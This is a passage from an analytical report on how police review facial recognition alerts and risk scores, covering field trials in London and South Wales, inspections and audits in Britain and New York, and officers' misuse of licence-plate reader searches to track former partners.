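Officers accepted 26 of the 42 alerts and stopped 22 people, 14 of whom had been misidentified. Eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were confirmed correct. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the identities of the people officers lost or those whose alerts they rejected.

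The officers' review helped somewhat, since 36% of the stops were correct, compared with 19% of the alerts. If every rejected alert was wrong, officers rejected 16 of 30 false matches and no correct ones, excluding the four people they lost. That would multiply the odds that an alert was correct by about 2.1. Even on this most favourable reading, the figure is lower than the 2.9 for Howard and colleagues' volunteers when they saw a "same person" label, although the volunteers judged different faces and did not have to deal with a crowd.

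At Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts, which were all wrong. They first rejected an alert on the third day, in Soho, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. Rejections then became more common, and Fussey and Murray saw operators grow more confident in their own judgement. But some of the mistakes they caught were easy to spot. Two alerts paired people of different sexes, and another paired people of different ethnicities.

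### Stopping first and deciding later

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a description while they were still comparing the faces, so that their colleagues could start looking. Each time, their colleagues tried to stop the person, even if the control room later decided that the match was wrong. On the last day in Romford, officers disagreed about whether one woman was the person on the watchlist, and sent colleagues after her. The colleagues had already lost her when the officers decided that she was not. By then, the team's policy was to intervene whenever officers in the van disagreed about a match.

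Under this policy, adding a second reviewer lets more matches through. In New York's chain of approvals, any reviewer can presumably reject a match, but in the London van a match needed only one reviewer's support. In the earlier invented example of 40 right and 60 wrong candidates, two independent reviewers who could each trigger a police stop would pass about 39 right candidates and 31 wrong ones, so 56% of the leads would be correct, compared with 65% for one reviewer working alone.

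Officers caught some wanted people by acting before the control room had decided, or against its decision. In Soho, one officer was concluding from an age difference that a match was probably wrong, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the person. That was the only correct match of the day. In Romford, officers in the street stopped somebody whom the control room had rejected, and that match was also correct. If the officers had waited for the control room and followed its decisions, they would probably have missed two of the eight people whom the trials correctly identified.

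The Romford officers could overrule decisions made in the van because they had handheld devices that received the alerts at the same time. The devices were supposed to be a further check on the control room's decision. In practice, officers holding them made the decisive judgement on five alerts, two of which were right and three wrong. The devices also had no threshold, so they displayed faces from the watchlist that scored too low to trigger an alert on the main system.

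The Metropolitan Police seems to have dealt with that last problem in its newer phone searches. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that, in a six-month pilot with 100 officers, the phones return a possible match only above a threshold. Officers must also try other reasonable ways of identifying the person before using the phone.

### How an alert shapes suspicion

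Police officers have always had discretion over whom to stop, but they normally begin with something they have noticed themselves. In *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021) argue that with live facial recognition, the software makes the initial recognition and the officer then interprets its suggestion and acts on it. By the time the officer compares the faces, the software has already flagged the passer-by as a possible match for someone the police want.

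The researchers based this argument on the London trials and 35 hours of observation in South Wales. South Wales Police used colours to mark why people were on the watchlist, and red meant that somebody might be dangerous. Some officers considered the type of offence when judging a match, although it has no bearing on whether two faces are alike. A criminal record had similarly swayed Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers.

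Similarity scores influenced decisions in the field more than police trainers intended. South Wales Police told operators to ignore the scores and concentrate on the pictures, but operators often read high scores aloud. In several London cases, a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. The early London briefings stressed that an alert alone never confirmed somebody's identity, but one officer there also claimed that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

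The working conditions gave officers little chance to question an alert. One afternoon in Soho, the radio and tablets failed, and an officer ran almost the length of Leicester Square to catch the person in an alert. The decision to pursue was nearly instant. A slower look at the pictures showed that the two people had different eye colours and that the passer-by lacked the moles on the watchlist face. On other days, almost nothing happened for hours, and Fussey and colleagues suggest that boredom may have made officers more tempted to act on a rare alert.

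Officers who acted on a match didn't necessarily believe it was correct. The observers saw officers with doubts go ahead, but couldn't always tell why. An officer who doubts a match may still think a two-minute identity check is better than risking letting a violent suspect go. If so, the presumption to intervene is a choice about which mistake is worse. More training in comparing faces would do little to change that choice, but a clear rule against stopping anyone until the review is complete might.

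Officers in South Wales also often rejected alerts. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the system produced 2,632 alerts, and officers found only 78 credible. Many of the watchlist photographs were poor. At the force's other deployments up to March 2018, officers accepted 80 of 268 alerts, or 30%. Disagreements over alerts always ended in an attempted stop in London, but not always in South Wales. One South Wales operator whose van was getting few correct alerts visibly lost trust in the system during the day.

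*Policing faces* (Urquhart and Miranda, 2021), a study of the views of 26 frontline officers, also describes concerns and scepticism about live facial recognition. Officers' attitudes therefore vary, and the same officer may become more or less trusting with experience. Officers in the London research may also have been more careful because researchers were present, which could make those results too favourable.

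### Errors outside the two pictures

Some unnecessary stops would have happened even if officers had compared faces perfectly. In Romford, officers correctly identified someone on the watchlist, then learned that the courts had already dealt with the case and the person was no longer wanted. The trial counted this as a correct match. An up-to-date watchlist would have prevented the stop.

Officers in Romford also stopped people who had not triggered an alert, because they covered their faces or turned away from the cameras. An officer photographed one of them with a handheld device and found that the person was wanted for a serious offence. Another man received a £90 fine for a public order offence after a confrontation with police, although a search found no match for him. The first day in Romford ended early because so many officers were busy with arrests of people who had refused to walk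 past the cameras.

Human review of alerts does not protect people who are stopped for avoiding a camera, because there is no alert to review. A force could reduce these stops by instructing officers that avoiding a camera is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

### Fewer false alerts, but not necessarily better reviewers

The Metropolitan Police now reports that its system is far more accurate. The earlier POST figures include 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that the cameras scanned more than three million faces, which gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025.

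Use is still growing. Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. According to UKNIP, the force attributes more than 3,000 arrests since 2024 to the programme.

In six days of the early trials, officers rejected more than a third of the alerts but still wrongly stopped 14 people. With only ten false alerts in a year, officers would have made fewer wrong stops even if they had got much worse at checking alerts and accepted all ten. If they still accepted 14 out of every 30 false alerts, as they did at best in those trials, ten false alerts would lead to about five wrong stops.

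The scores from Soho and Romford show how the threshold setting can produce the same effect. Every alert there that officers rejected, or that proved wrong, scored 0.61 or less. A threshold of 0.64, which Devon and Cornwall now uses, would have prevented all of these alerts without any change in the officers' behaviour. It would also have removed five of the eight correct matches. Newer software can do better because it separates correct matches from wrong ones more clearly.

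*A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) distinguishes the system's precision, the share of all its alerts that are correct, from officer precision, the share of checked matches that prove correct. In the London trials, the system's precision was 19% and the officers' was 36%. In the recent figures, the system's precision is 99.5%, so officers would also reach 99.5% if they stopped everyone it flagged. A rise in officer precision from 36% to over 99% could therefore happen without any improvement by officers.

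Ten false alerts a year are too few to measure how well officers reject them, since one decision changes the rejection rate by ten percentage points. The force could collect more evidence by replaying old false alerts to its operators, mixed with correct ones, under the time limits they face in the street.

A low false alert rate can also conceal poor results, because it divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* describes a British Transport Police trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. The trial's false alert rate was therefore about 0.0002%, slightly better than the Metropolitan Police's. The Metropolitan Police's recent figures look good on both this rate and the share of alerts that are false, so this objection applies less to them than to the early trials.

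Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, which raises a question about race. According to the BBC, the force said the sample was very small, and wrote in its report that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past were Black. If the system treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time if half the passers-by were Black, but only about 0.2% of the time if 30% were.

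### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Rare mistakes can still be serious if officers do not accept evidence against an alert. The Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, after a false alert. According to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, officers held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had given them several identity documents showing that he was not the person on the watchlist.

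The check in the street failed here, although it should be the stronger one. The officers with Thompson had the man himself and documents in his name, while officers in a control room have only two pictures. Documents can be false, so a further check might have been reasonable. It is harder to see why it took half an hour, or why the officers treated several documents as weaker evidence than a resemblance. The case shows that a reviewer may keep following an alert despite having contrary evidence, but a single case cannot show how often this happens.

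Yeung and Li, whose 2025 paper Computer Weekly summarises, argue that an alert alone does not give police in England and Wales the reasonable suspicion they need to detain someone. Officers may ask questions, but the person need not answer. However, Fussey's 2025 chapter *Facial recognition* states that UK police do regard a match as reasonable suspicion for a stop and search. If officers treat the alert as enough, they can detain someone who refuses to cooperate with optional questioning. During the Romford trials, officers could arrest people who refused a fingerprint check.

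Thompson sought a judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The force won, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the judgment confirmed that the force was using the technology lawfully. He also said the cameras had produced 12 false alerts in the previous year. The judgment affects whether police may continue to use live facial recognition, but officers can still handle a particular false alert badly under a lawful policy.

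### When officers leave a risk score unchanged

An officer who stops the wrong person after a face match can usually discover the mistake within minutes. Mistakes in risk scores take longer to discover. Spain's VioGén system rates the danger to victims of partner violence, and police officers can change its rating. If the rating is too low and the officer doesn't change it, the mistake may become apparent only when the partner attacks again.

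One way to monitor such a tool is to measure the override rate, which is how often officers change its answer. According to Computer Weekly, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens recommended to a House of Lords committee in 2021 that police monitor how often people depart from a tool's advice, and in what circumstances. Police need to know the circumstances because the rate alone has at least two explanations.

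Suppose officers review 1,000 of a system's ratings and change 50, an override rate of 5%. They may have considered every case and agreed with the system 950 times, or they may have approved nearly everything without much thought. A supervisor could tell which if the officers had written down their own ratings before seeing the system's. If the two ratings differed in only 50 cases, the low override rate would reflect agreement, but if they differed in 200, officers would have given way to the system in 150.

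Officers who defer to the system are not always wrong to do so, since its rating may be more accurate than theirs. Officers who agree with it can also be wrong, because they may share an incorrect assumption built into the tool, and the Dutch officers trusted advice more when it matched their instinct. Police therefore need to know which ratings officers changed as well as how many. If the system had rated 100 of the 1,000 victims too low and officers changed 50 ratings, the override rate would be 5%. Those changes could correct half of the mistakes if they were well chosen, but only about five if they were made at random.

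Later violence offers some evidence about which ratings were wrong, but it is hard to interpret. If an officer raises a rating and no attack follows, the increase may have been unnecessary, or any extra protection it brought the victim may have worked. Serious violence after an unchanged low rating is easier to learn from, although even a good assessor cannot predict every attack. To reduce this problem, experienced assessors could rate a random sample of cases from the original files, without seeing the system's rating, the officer's decision or what happened next.

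Police would also need to follow the override rate as the tool changes. Officers in Cardiff rejected 97% of the Champions League alerts, while those in the London trials rejected 38%. This does not mean the Cardiff officers were better reviewers, because their watchlist had worse photographs and they had far more implausible matches to dismiss. A falling override rate may likewise be good news if a new version of a risk tool makes fewer mistakes. If the tool gets worse and officers change no more ratings than before, they are probably deferring to it.

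## Inspections and surveys of whether the safeguards are carried out

Experiments can show how well people compare faces, but not whether a busy police officer makes the comparison at all or looks for other evidence before arresting somebody. Inspectors, regulators and auditors in Britain and the United States have tried to find that out, mostly by reading policies and records and interviewing staff.

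### Matches without corroboration in England and Wales

The operator and the investigator should both check the result of a retrospective search. In November 2025 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how forces use these searches. The inspectorate published its report a year later.

Investigators did not always corroborate a facial recognition match before acting on it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

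Finding few bad cases is only reassuring if the inspectors read a lot of files. British police request more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one search in ten gives an investigator a name to pursue, and that investigators rely too heavily on 1% of those names. There would then be about 300 bad cases across the country every year, but inspectors who read the files on 200 of those names would expect to find only two.

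Less experienced investigators had the weakest understanding of the rules. HMICFRS reports in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some of them did not realise they had to corroborate a potential match. According to Biometric Update, less experienced investigators are also more likely than their experienced colleagues to request a search.

Most guidance and training is for the operators who search the Police National Database, not for the investigators who receive the results. Forces might gain more by focusing on investigators, because short courses seem better at teaching rules than at improving face comparison. HMICFRS wants the College of Policing to make sure national training for investigators includes guidance on these searches.

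Inspectors also found custody photographs in the searchable gallery that forces should have deleted. The people in them can therefore still appear on a candidate list. Operators can't prevent this by comparing faces more carefully, because they can't tell from a face that the picture should have been deleted. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that Merseyside Police have avoided deploying facial recognition because of concern about some 300,000 mugshots.

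Police chiefs raised the threshold of the database's algorithm and then lowered it again in late 2024. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether bias in the algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Such cases could have gone unnoticed, since forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used the searches and would probably also struggle to trace an arrest back to a biased result.

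The campaign group Big Brother Watch reads the report more harshly and says that police "aren't even logging" their use of retrospective searches. Biometric Update describes record-keeping as inconsistent, which suggests that some forces do keep records. Suspects may have trouble finding out how police identified them if the force kept poor records.

HMICFRS considers the searches a valuable tool and wants police to continue them. It earlier urged forces to make more of them, when the total was about 250,000 a year. The police chiefs' council welcomed that advice, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Searches have since risen by about a fifth. If the software, its settings and the kind of pictures police submit stayed the same, the number of wrong candidates would have risen by about a fifth too. The inspection gives little sign that checks on those candidates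 improved to match.

### What database users know

The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users at the same time as the inspection. Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, Biometric Update reports. About a third did not know that a match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification.

The training figure suggests that few forces give their users a regular refresher that they remember. It does not show that two-thirds of users have never been trained, because some may have forgotten a course and others may clearly remember one they took two years ago.

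The answers about evidence are more worrying because they concern a basic rule. But the survey figure probably overstates how many officers would act on a match alone. It combines those who wrongly believe that a match is enough with those who are unsure, who may ask a colleague before making an arrest.

Only 779 people answered, or 13% of the roughly 6,000 eligible users. People could decide whether to answer, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. The figure of one-third may therefore be off by more than the three percentage points or so expected if the Home Office had chosen the 779 at random and all of them had replied.

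Officers who run face searches every week are probably more likely to answer a survey about them, and they may know the rules better than occasional users. If so, the true share of users who were wrong or unsure would be higher than a third. Officers who are unhappy with their training may also have been more willing to reply, which would make the training figure too pessimistic.

If one in six of the people who didn't answer were wrong or unsure about what a match is worth, the share among all users would be about 19%. If half of them were, it would be about 48%. Even 19% would be more than 1,100 people with access to the database.

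The survey probably also missed many of the investigators who ask a colleague to run a search, because they don't need access to the database. These investigators decide whether to make an arrest, and the inspectors found that the less experienced ones had the weakest understanding. A survey that gave investigators a short test, instead of asking what they remember, would provide better evidence about the risk of a wrongful arrest.

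### Auditing one search in a hundred

Police forces in England and Wales must audit 1% of their retrospective face searches. HMICFRS used figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council to check whether they did, and LBC reports the results.

| What the force did | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
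| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

These figures add up to 43, the number of local police forces in England and Wales. Only 12 of them, or 28%, demonstrably met the requirement. Some of the 22 without a complete return may still have carried out the audits, so as many as 34 forces may have met it. At least nine forces were unable to do the audits.

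Forces have little excuse for not having an auditor, since a force that makes 1,000 searches a year has to check only ten files. Giving auditors the task without access to the database is nearly as bad. Both problems would be easy to fix, and the police chiefs' council could have found them by asking each force two questions.

Even if the smallest forces complied fully, they would learn little from their audits. Suppose investigators fail to corroborate a match after 2% of a force's searches, and the auditor picks files at random and recognises every failure. A force that runs 1,000 searches and audits ten of them has about an 18% chance of finding even one failure. At the same audit rate, the chance rises to about 64% with 5,000 searches and to over 99% with 25,000.

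Forces' workloads differ by at least that much. In the year to March 2026, two forces made more than 25,000 requests each, while several made fewer than 1,000. Small forces would learn much more from auditing a fixed minimum, such as 100 files (or every file, if a force has fewer), than from auditing a flat percentage. HMICFRS has asked for a review of the audit requirements by 30 June 2027, so police could make this change soon.

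### Better results for live cameras than for desk searches

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, also audited how police use facial recognition. By August 2026 it had published five audits, one covering both South Wales and Gwent and the others covering Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. The forces took part voluntarily. Auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology.

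The ICO found in *Facial recognition in policing* that forces had generally identified a lawful basis for their work, took care not to use more data than they needed in live deployments and had procedures for reporting data breaches. It also found inconsistencies that required significant improvement.

Forces complied better with data protection rules when they used live cameras than when they searched stored images, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester both received a "reasonable" rating for live use. West Yorkshire received the same rating for searching stored images, but Greater Manchester received a "limited" rating because it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined responsibilities.

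Greater Manchester's officers ran 5,290 face searches on the database in 2023–24, according to figures in the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025). South Wales ran 1,727 and the Metropolitan Police 31,078. Without defined roles, the operator and the investigator in a Manchester case may each assume that the other is responsible for establishing the person's identity.

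The ICO later audited the Metropolitan Police and found a similar pattern. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 18 recommendations for retrospective and 11 for live facial recognition. Three were urgent, all about retrospective searches. Both uses were rated "reasonable", so a force can receive that rating even when some recommendations are urgent.

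Staff told the auditors that they search the national database only when the force's own system finds no match, but the force had not documented this process properly. The order of searches affects the risk to innocent people, because a person missing from the local database may also be missing from the national one, which contains many more lookalikes that the software could wrongly match.

The Metropolitan Police did not give operators of live cameras refresher training or officially record who had completed their training. This is a basic weakness because the force relies on trained staff to judge alerts.

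Safeguards are probably carried out better for live facial recognition because it is public and happens in separate operations. A superintendent has to authorise each deployment, people can see the van, and campaigners and journalists ask for the results. Retrospective searches have been routine desk work since 2013, and an investigator can request one without anybody outside the force knowing. Local policies on these searches are also patchier, and some forces rely on limited national guidance.

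The better ratings do not show that officers at live cameras are better at rejecting false matches. The ICO audits compliance with data protection law, which covers accuracy but also retention periods, registers of data and the role of data protection officers. Essex Police recorded only one false match in 383,000 scans in its own assessment, so auditors would have had almost no evidence in that record for judging human review.

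The five audits produced 107 recommendations, of which the forces fully accepted 93 and partly accepted the other 14. The recommendations to police include better logging, internal audits, standards for image quality and regular accuracy checks. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO also urges all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the choice of people on a watchlist. The number of recommendations the forces have carried out when auditors return will be more useful than the number they accepted.

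### Missing reviews at the New York Police Department

The Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD, a city watchdog, reported in November 2026 on whether officers follow the department's rules for reviewing matches. It concluded that the department had "largely" complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology but had broken some of its own policies.

Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that the NYPD's Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. The watchdog reported that in a different unit, the Intelligence Division, about 33% of searches were marked in the division's own records for 2024 and 2025 as having had no supervisory review. That percentage does not apply to the 26,000 analyses.

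The missing reviews may not all be violations, because the watchdog found the written requirements ambiguous. The NYPD policy described earlier requires a supervisor's approval before a match goes to a detective. If the policy requires nothing more, a search that produced no promising candidate needs no approval. The share of the division's searches that gave a detective an unapproved match could then be anywhere from zero, if none of the unreviewed searches produced a lead, to a third, if all of them did.

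The department could resolve the ambiguity by counting the leads sent to detectives and checking how many had a supervisor's approval. The watchdog recommended that supervisors consistently approve potential matches. This would remove the ambiguity for future searches, but it would not show whether the earlier gaps harmed anyone.

Peer review was even harder to assess because authorised units had failed to document it. Colleagues may still have reviewed the faces carefully, but the department can't prove that to a defendant, and it can't learn from a review if nobody recorded which candidate the reviewer doubted.

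The watchdog also examined searches of galleries outside the department. Logs from October 2023 to October 2025 contained 98 approved requests, all from the Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, for searches by US Customs and Border Protection. The approvals did not follow the policy in force at the time. The records contained little explanation for the approvals and no refusals.

The lack of refusals may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it may also be that officers ask only when they have a strong case, or that a supervisor turns down weak requests in conversation before anyone logs them. Even if officials refused 3% of requests on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no refusals in 98 requests. The bigger problem is therefore that the log doesn't explain the approvals. If it did, a reader could judge whether they were justified, even if every request succeeded.

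The policy forbids altering the face in a probe image, but the department's software included a paintbrush tool and let users export photographs to edit elsewhere. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively, and said that current staff do not. Someone who reviews a match against an edited probe image may confirm a resemblance that the editing created.

New York City's Local Law 55 of 2025 now requires the NYPD to record any changes to an image, keep both the original and edited versions, and audit its facial recognition every year. With both versions, a later reviewer could compare the candidate with the face the camera recorded. In 2022, the NYPD had rejected similar recommendations from the watchdog.

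The department replied that it had since moved the Intelligence Division's searches into one centre and put requests into a central case management system. A single system should make it easier to see which matches lack approval, and perhaps to block a report until a supervisor has signed it.

This review began after the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, asked the inspector general in August 2025 to investigate what it called *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). The society alleged, among other things, that police used other agencies to get around the department's restrictions, such as when an investigator obtained a search through the fire department. The findings came about 15 months later.

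The watchdog had ten staff in May 2026, down from as many as 37 in 2017, according to Streetsblog's *Mayor Mamdani Has Not Staffed Up NYPD Oversight Office* (2026). It used to handle about two dozen investigations into police policy at a time, but had five open in April. With so few staff, the office may not find another unit's missing reviews unless somebody complains. The annual audits that the new law requires could therefore be valuable if the auditors publish what they find.

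### Federal agencies that could not say what their staff used

American federal agencies have struggled even to keep track of which systems their staff search. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2021 that 14 agencies had used facial recognition in criminal investigations. All 14 had staff who used systems owned by others, such as state police or private companies, but only one agency knew which systems those were, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds fed agencies ignorant about basic police biometric programs*.

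An agency that doesn't know which systems its agents use can't enforce a training requirement. It might train everyone on its own software while an agent runs pictures through a company's website that searches different galleries, without being taught what the results mean. The agency's records would then show that all its staff were trained, even though some had run searches on a system they weren't trained to use.

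Some agencies have been slow to correct this. GAO recommended that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives track which outside systems its employees use. The Justice Department, the bureau's parent agency, issued an interim policy in December 2023 that required its agencies to set up such tracking, but then put the final policy on hold. The bureau told auditors that it had not drafted its own policy because of the hold. In March 2026, almost five years after the first findings, GAO still considered the recommendation only partly addressed.

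The Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, acted sooner. From December 2022, its criminal investigators needed a director's approval for each use of facial recognition, and the agency had to keep the approvals for auditors. GAO accepted that this solved the tracking problem. It had also asked the agency to assess the privacy and accuracy risks of outside systems, but dropped the request after officials said in May 2024 that they had no plans to use such systems.

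Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* reports that less than two years later the investigators bought a $63,000 subscription to Clearview AI, a private facial recognition service. Officials may have meant what they said in 2024 and later changed their minds, and the approval procedure may still apply. But GAO had withdrawn its request for a risk assessment because of a plan that had since changed, and the closed recommendation did not require anyone to reopen it.

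An auditor could avoid this by closing such a recommendation only on condition that the agency completes the assessment before it buys access to another system. Any inspection of police tools can go out of date in the same way. A force may pass an audit in spring and by autumn have new software, a larger gallery and different people reviewing the matches.

### Completed checks and caught errors

Suppose two police forces each review 100 candidates, 60 of whom are the wrong person. In the first force, reviewers accept every candidate and sign every form. In the second, they reject 42 of the 60 wrong candidates, but a tenth of the forms are missing. An inspector who counts signatures would rate the first force higher, although it passes investigators the names of 60 innocent people and the second passes them 18.

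Most of the inspection findings are about whether a force has a policy, whether a supervisor signed, or whether an auditor read enough files. Inspectors can collect these facts quickly and compare them between forces. To judge whether a reviewer was right, they would have to know who was actually in the picture, which police may never find out.

An inspection can show that a safeguard gave no protection in a particular case, since a supervisor who never saw a match can't have stopped a mistake in it. A finding that the supervisor did see the match is much weaker evidence that the safeguard worked, because the supervisor may have approved it without noticing the mistake.

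HMICFRS came closest to examining errors when it found cases where officers had relied too heavily on a match. Inspectors could only have reached that conclusion by comparing officers' actions with the evidence available to them. To give an error rate, they would need to report how many cases they examined, how they chose them and how many contained a match that later proved wrong.

The 1% audit could provide such figures without much extra work. If every force complied, auditors would look at roughly 3,000 searches a year. For each one, they could give the probe image and the candidate list to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision. They could also check whether the investigator recorded independent evidence before an arrest. Frequent disagreement between reviewers would show that at least one of them was often wrong, though not which one.

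New York may already have some evidence like this by accident. The watchdog warned that the NYPD's separate record systems could lead to duplicate searches with conflicting results. If two units searched for the same unknown person and settled on different names, at least one was wrong. The old logs would be worth searching for such pairs, since a central system should make them rarer.

British forces would also have to record what happens to a match after the operator passes it on. HMICFRS wants the police chiefs' council to decide by the end of 2027 what information forces must collect. It praised West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal, a program for managing and analysing searches, as an effective example. The most useful records would be the candidates that reviewers rejected, the evidence that later confirmed or cleared a suspect, and the stage at which somebody noticed a wrong match.

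The British government plans a law on police facial recognition and an independent body with the power to pause its use. According to Biometric Update, police would have to show through independent tests that the technology does not discriminate by age, sex or race. The new body could demand similar tests of the people who review the results, using the software their force has bought, because Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers catch a larger share of the mistakes made by some products than by others.

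## Access limits and search logs against deliberate misuse

An officer who wants to track a former partner's car can usually do so with the login that comes with the job, so restricting searches to police staff doesn't prevent this misuse. Catching it depends on someone noticing from the audit log that an authorised person, using an approved system, had no proper reason to search.

Most of the recent cases involve American number-plate readers made by Flock Safety, the leading supplier according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026). Flock's roughly 120,000 cameras record about 20 billion plate scans a month. Officers can search these scans without a warrant. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers over unauthorised use of plate readers. In 26 of the cases,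 investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, former partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

A partner at one of Flock's investors told the newspaper that this was an "infinitesimally small number". Flock has 140,000 active users and featured in 46 of the 50 cases, which is about one user in 3,000. But that rate includes only officers who were caught, and the total rose quickly once people started looking. Boston 25 News' *Affidavit* (2026) reports that the Post confirmed more than a dozen further cases within weeks. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, listed 197 incidents by September, though some are camera errors.

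### People who already have access

The accused held a wide range of police jobs. They include the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, and several detectives. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) also lists a supervisor in a Georgia police department's real-time crime centre. Milwaukee prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock, alleging that he had misused it too. A rule limiting searches to sworn officers would still have allowed most of these people to search.

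Some agencies have since restricted access further. FOX 26's *Former Katy police officer charged with stalking, misuse of official information* reports that after its own case, the police department in Katy, Texas, limited searches to officers with an investigative role. WPDH's *NY Investigator Accused of Abusing Flock Cameras to Track her Ex* reports that the sheriff's office in Albany County, New York, now lets only supervisors search. If one person in 1,000 would misuse access, cutting 500 logins to 50 would lower the expected number of misusers from 0.5 to 0.05, assuming the 50 are as honest as the rest. Katy's rule would not have prevented the Albany County case, because the accused there was a senior investigator.

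Officers without access can also use a colleague's account or ask a colleague to search for them. The Institute for Justice describes an Indianapolis officer who allegedly used another officer's account to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Its database also lists a deputy in Hall County, Georgia, who resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no login. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), announced that users must now give a second proof of identity besides their password. That should make a borrowed password less useful, but it can't stop officers with access from running searches for a colleague.

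Making officers ask a specialist to run searches, as New York detectives must for face searches, lets a second person block misuse, but only if that person is willing to refuse. In August 2025, internal affairs investigators in San Diego suspected an officer of having a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim he had met on a call. They asked the supervisor of the police centre that specialises in plate readers to check whether her car and the officer's had been in the same place. The supervisor ran the search, which found nothing, according to KPBS's *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (2026).

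Nobody in San Diego ran the search for private reasons, and the investigation upheld six allegations against the officer. But the vice-chair of the city's privacy board thinks the search broke the rules because the woman police tracked was not a suspect. A log entry could show that a designated user had searched for a genuine internal investigation, but it would not settle whether police should have tracked her.

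### How the cases came to light

These cases all involve searches made in 2025 or 2026. Several are still allegations.

| Place | Searches | What brought them to light |
|---|---|---|
| Haines City, Florida | 717 for an estranged wife's car | A reporter contacted the wife |
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 for two cars registered to the mother of the officer's child | Flock's automated audit tool |
| Mooresville, North Carolina | 31, to track a boyfriend's ex-wife | An audit by the police department |
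| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 179 for a partner and her former partner | One of them looked up their own plate on a website that publishes search logs |
| Albany County, New York | Over 4,000, about 3,000 of them for an ex-girlfriend's car | A tip from outside the sheriff's office |
| Katy, Texas | Repeated searches for an ex-wife's car | Her complaint |
| Braselton, Georgia | About 600 for an ex-girlfriend and her daughter | The police chief told the ex-girlfriend he had used Flock, and she went to court |

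The Haines City officer went to his supervisor only after his wife texted him that The Washington Post had contacted her, according to Boston 25 News. He had looked up her car 280 times in September 2025 alone. Counting that month's searches by plate could have exposed the problem almost a year earlier. *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras* (Shapiro, 2026) describes a better outcome in Mooresville, where the department's own audit found far fewer searches.

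Most entries on the Institute for Justice's list of stalking cases give no account of how the case began. Of the rest, at least seven cases are attributed to a journalist's inquiries or published logs, at least six to an internal audit, and at least four to a victim's complaint or request for a protection order. The institute's summary that only "a few" cases began with internal investigations therefore seems a slight understatement now. Four of the six audit cases date from May 2026 or later, after Flock had launched its automated audit tool and newspapers had begun asking questions.

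It is hard to compare places by their number of misuse cases. Georgia has the most, which The Center Square's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* attributes to its police being among the first to use the cameras. But several Georgia agencies found cases through audits, so part of the difference may be that they looked harder.

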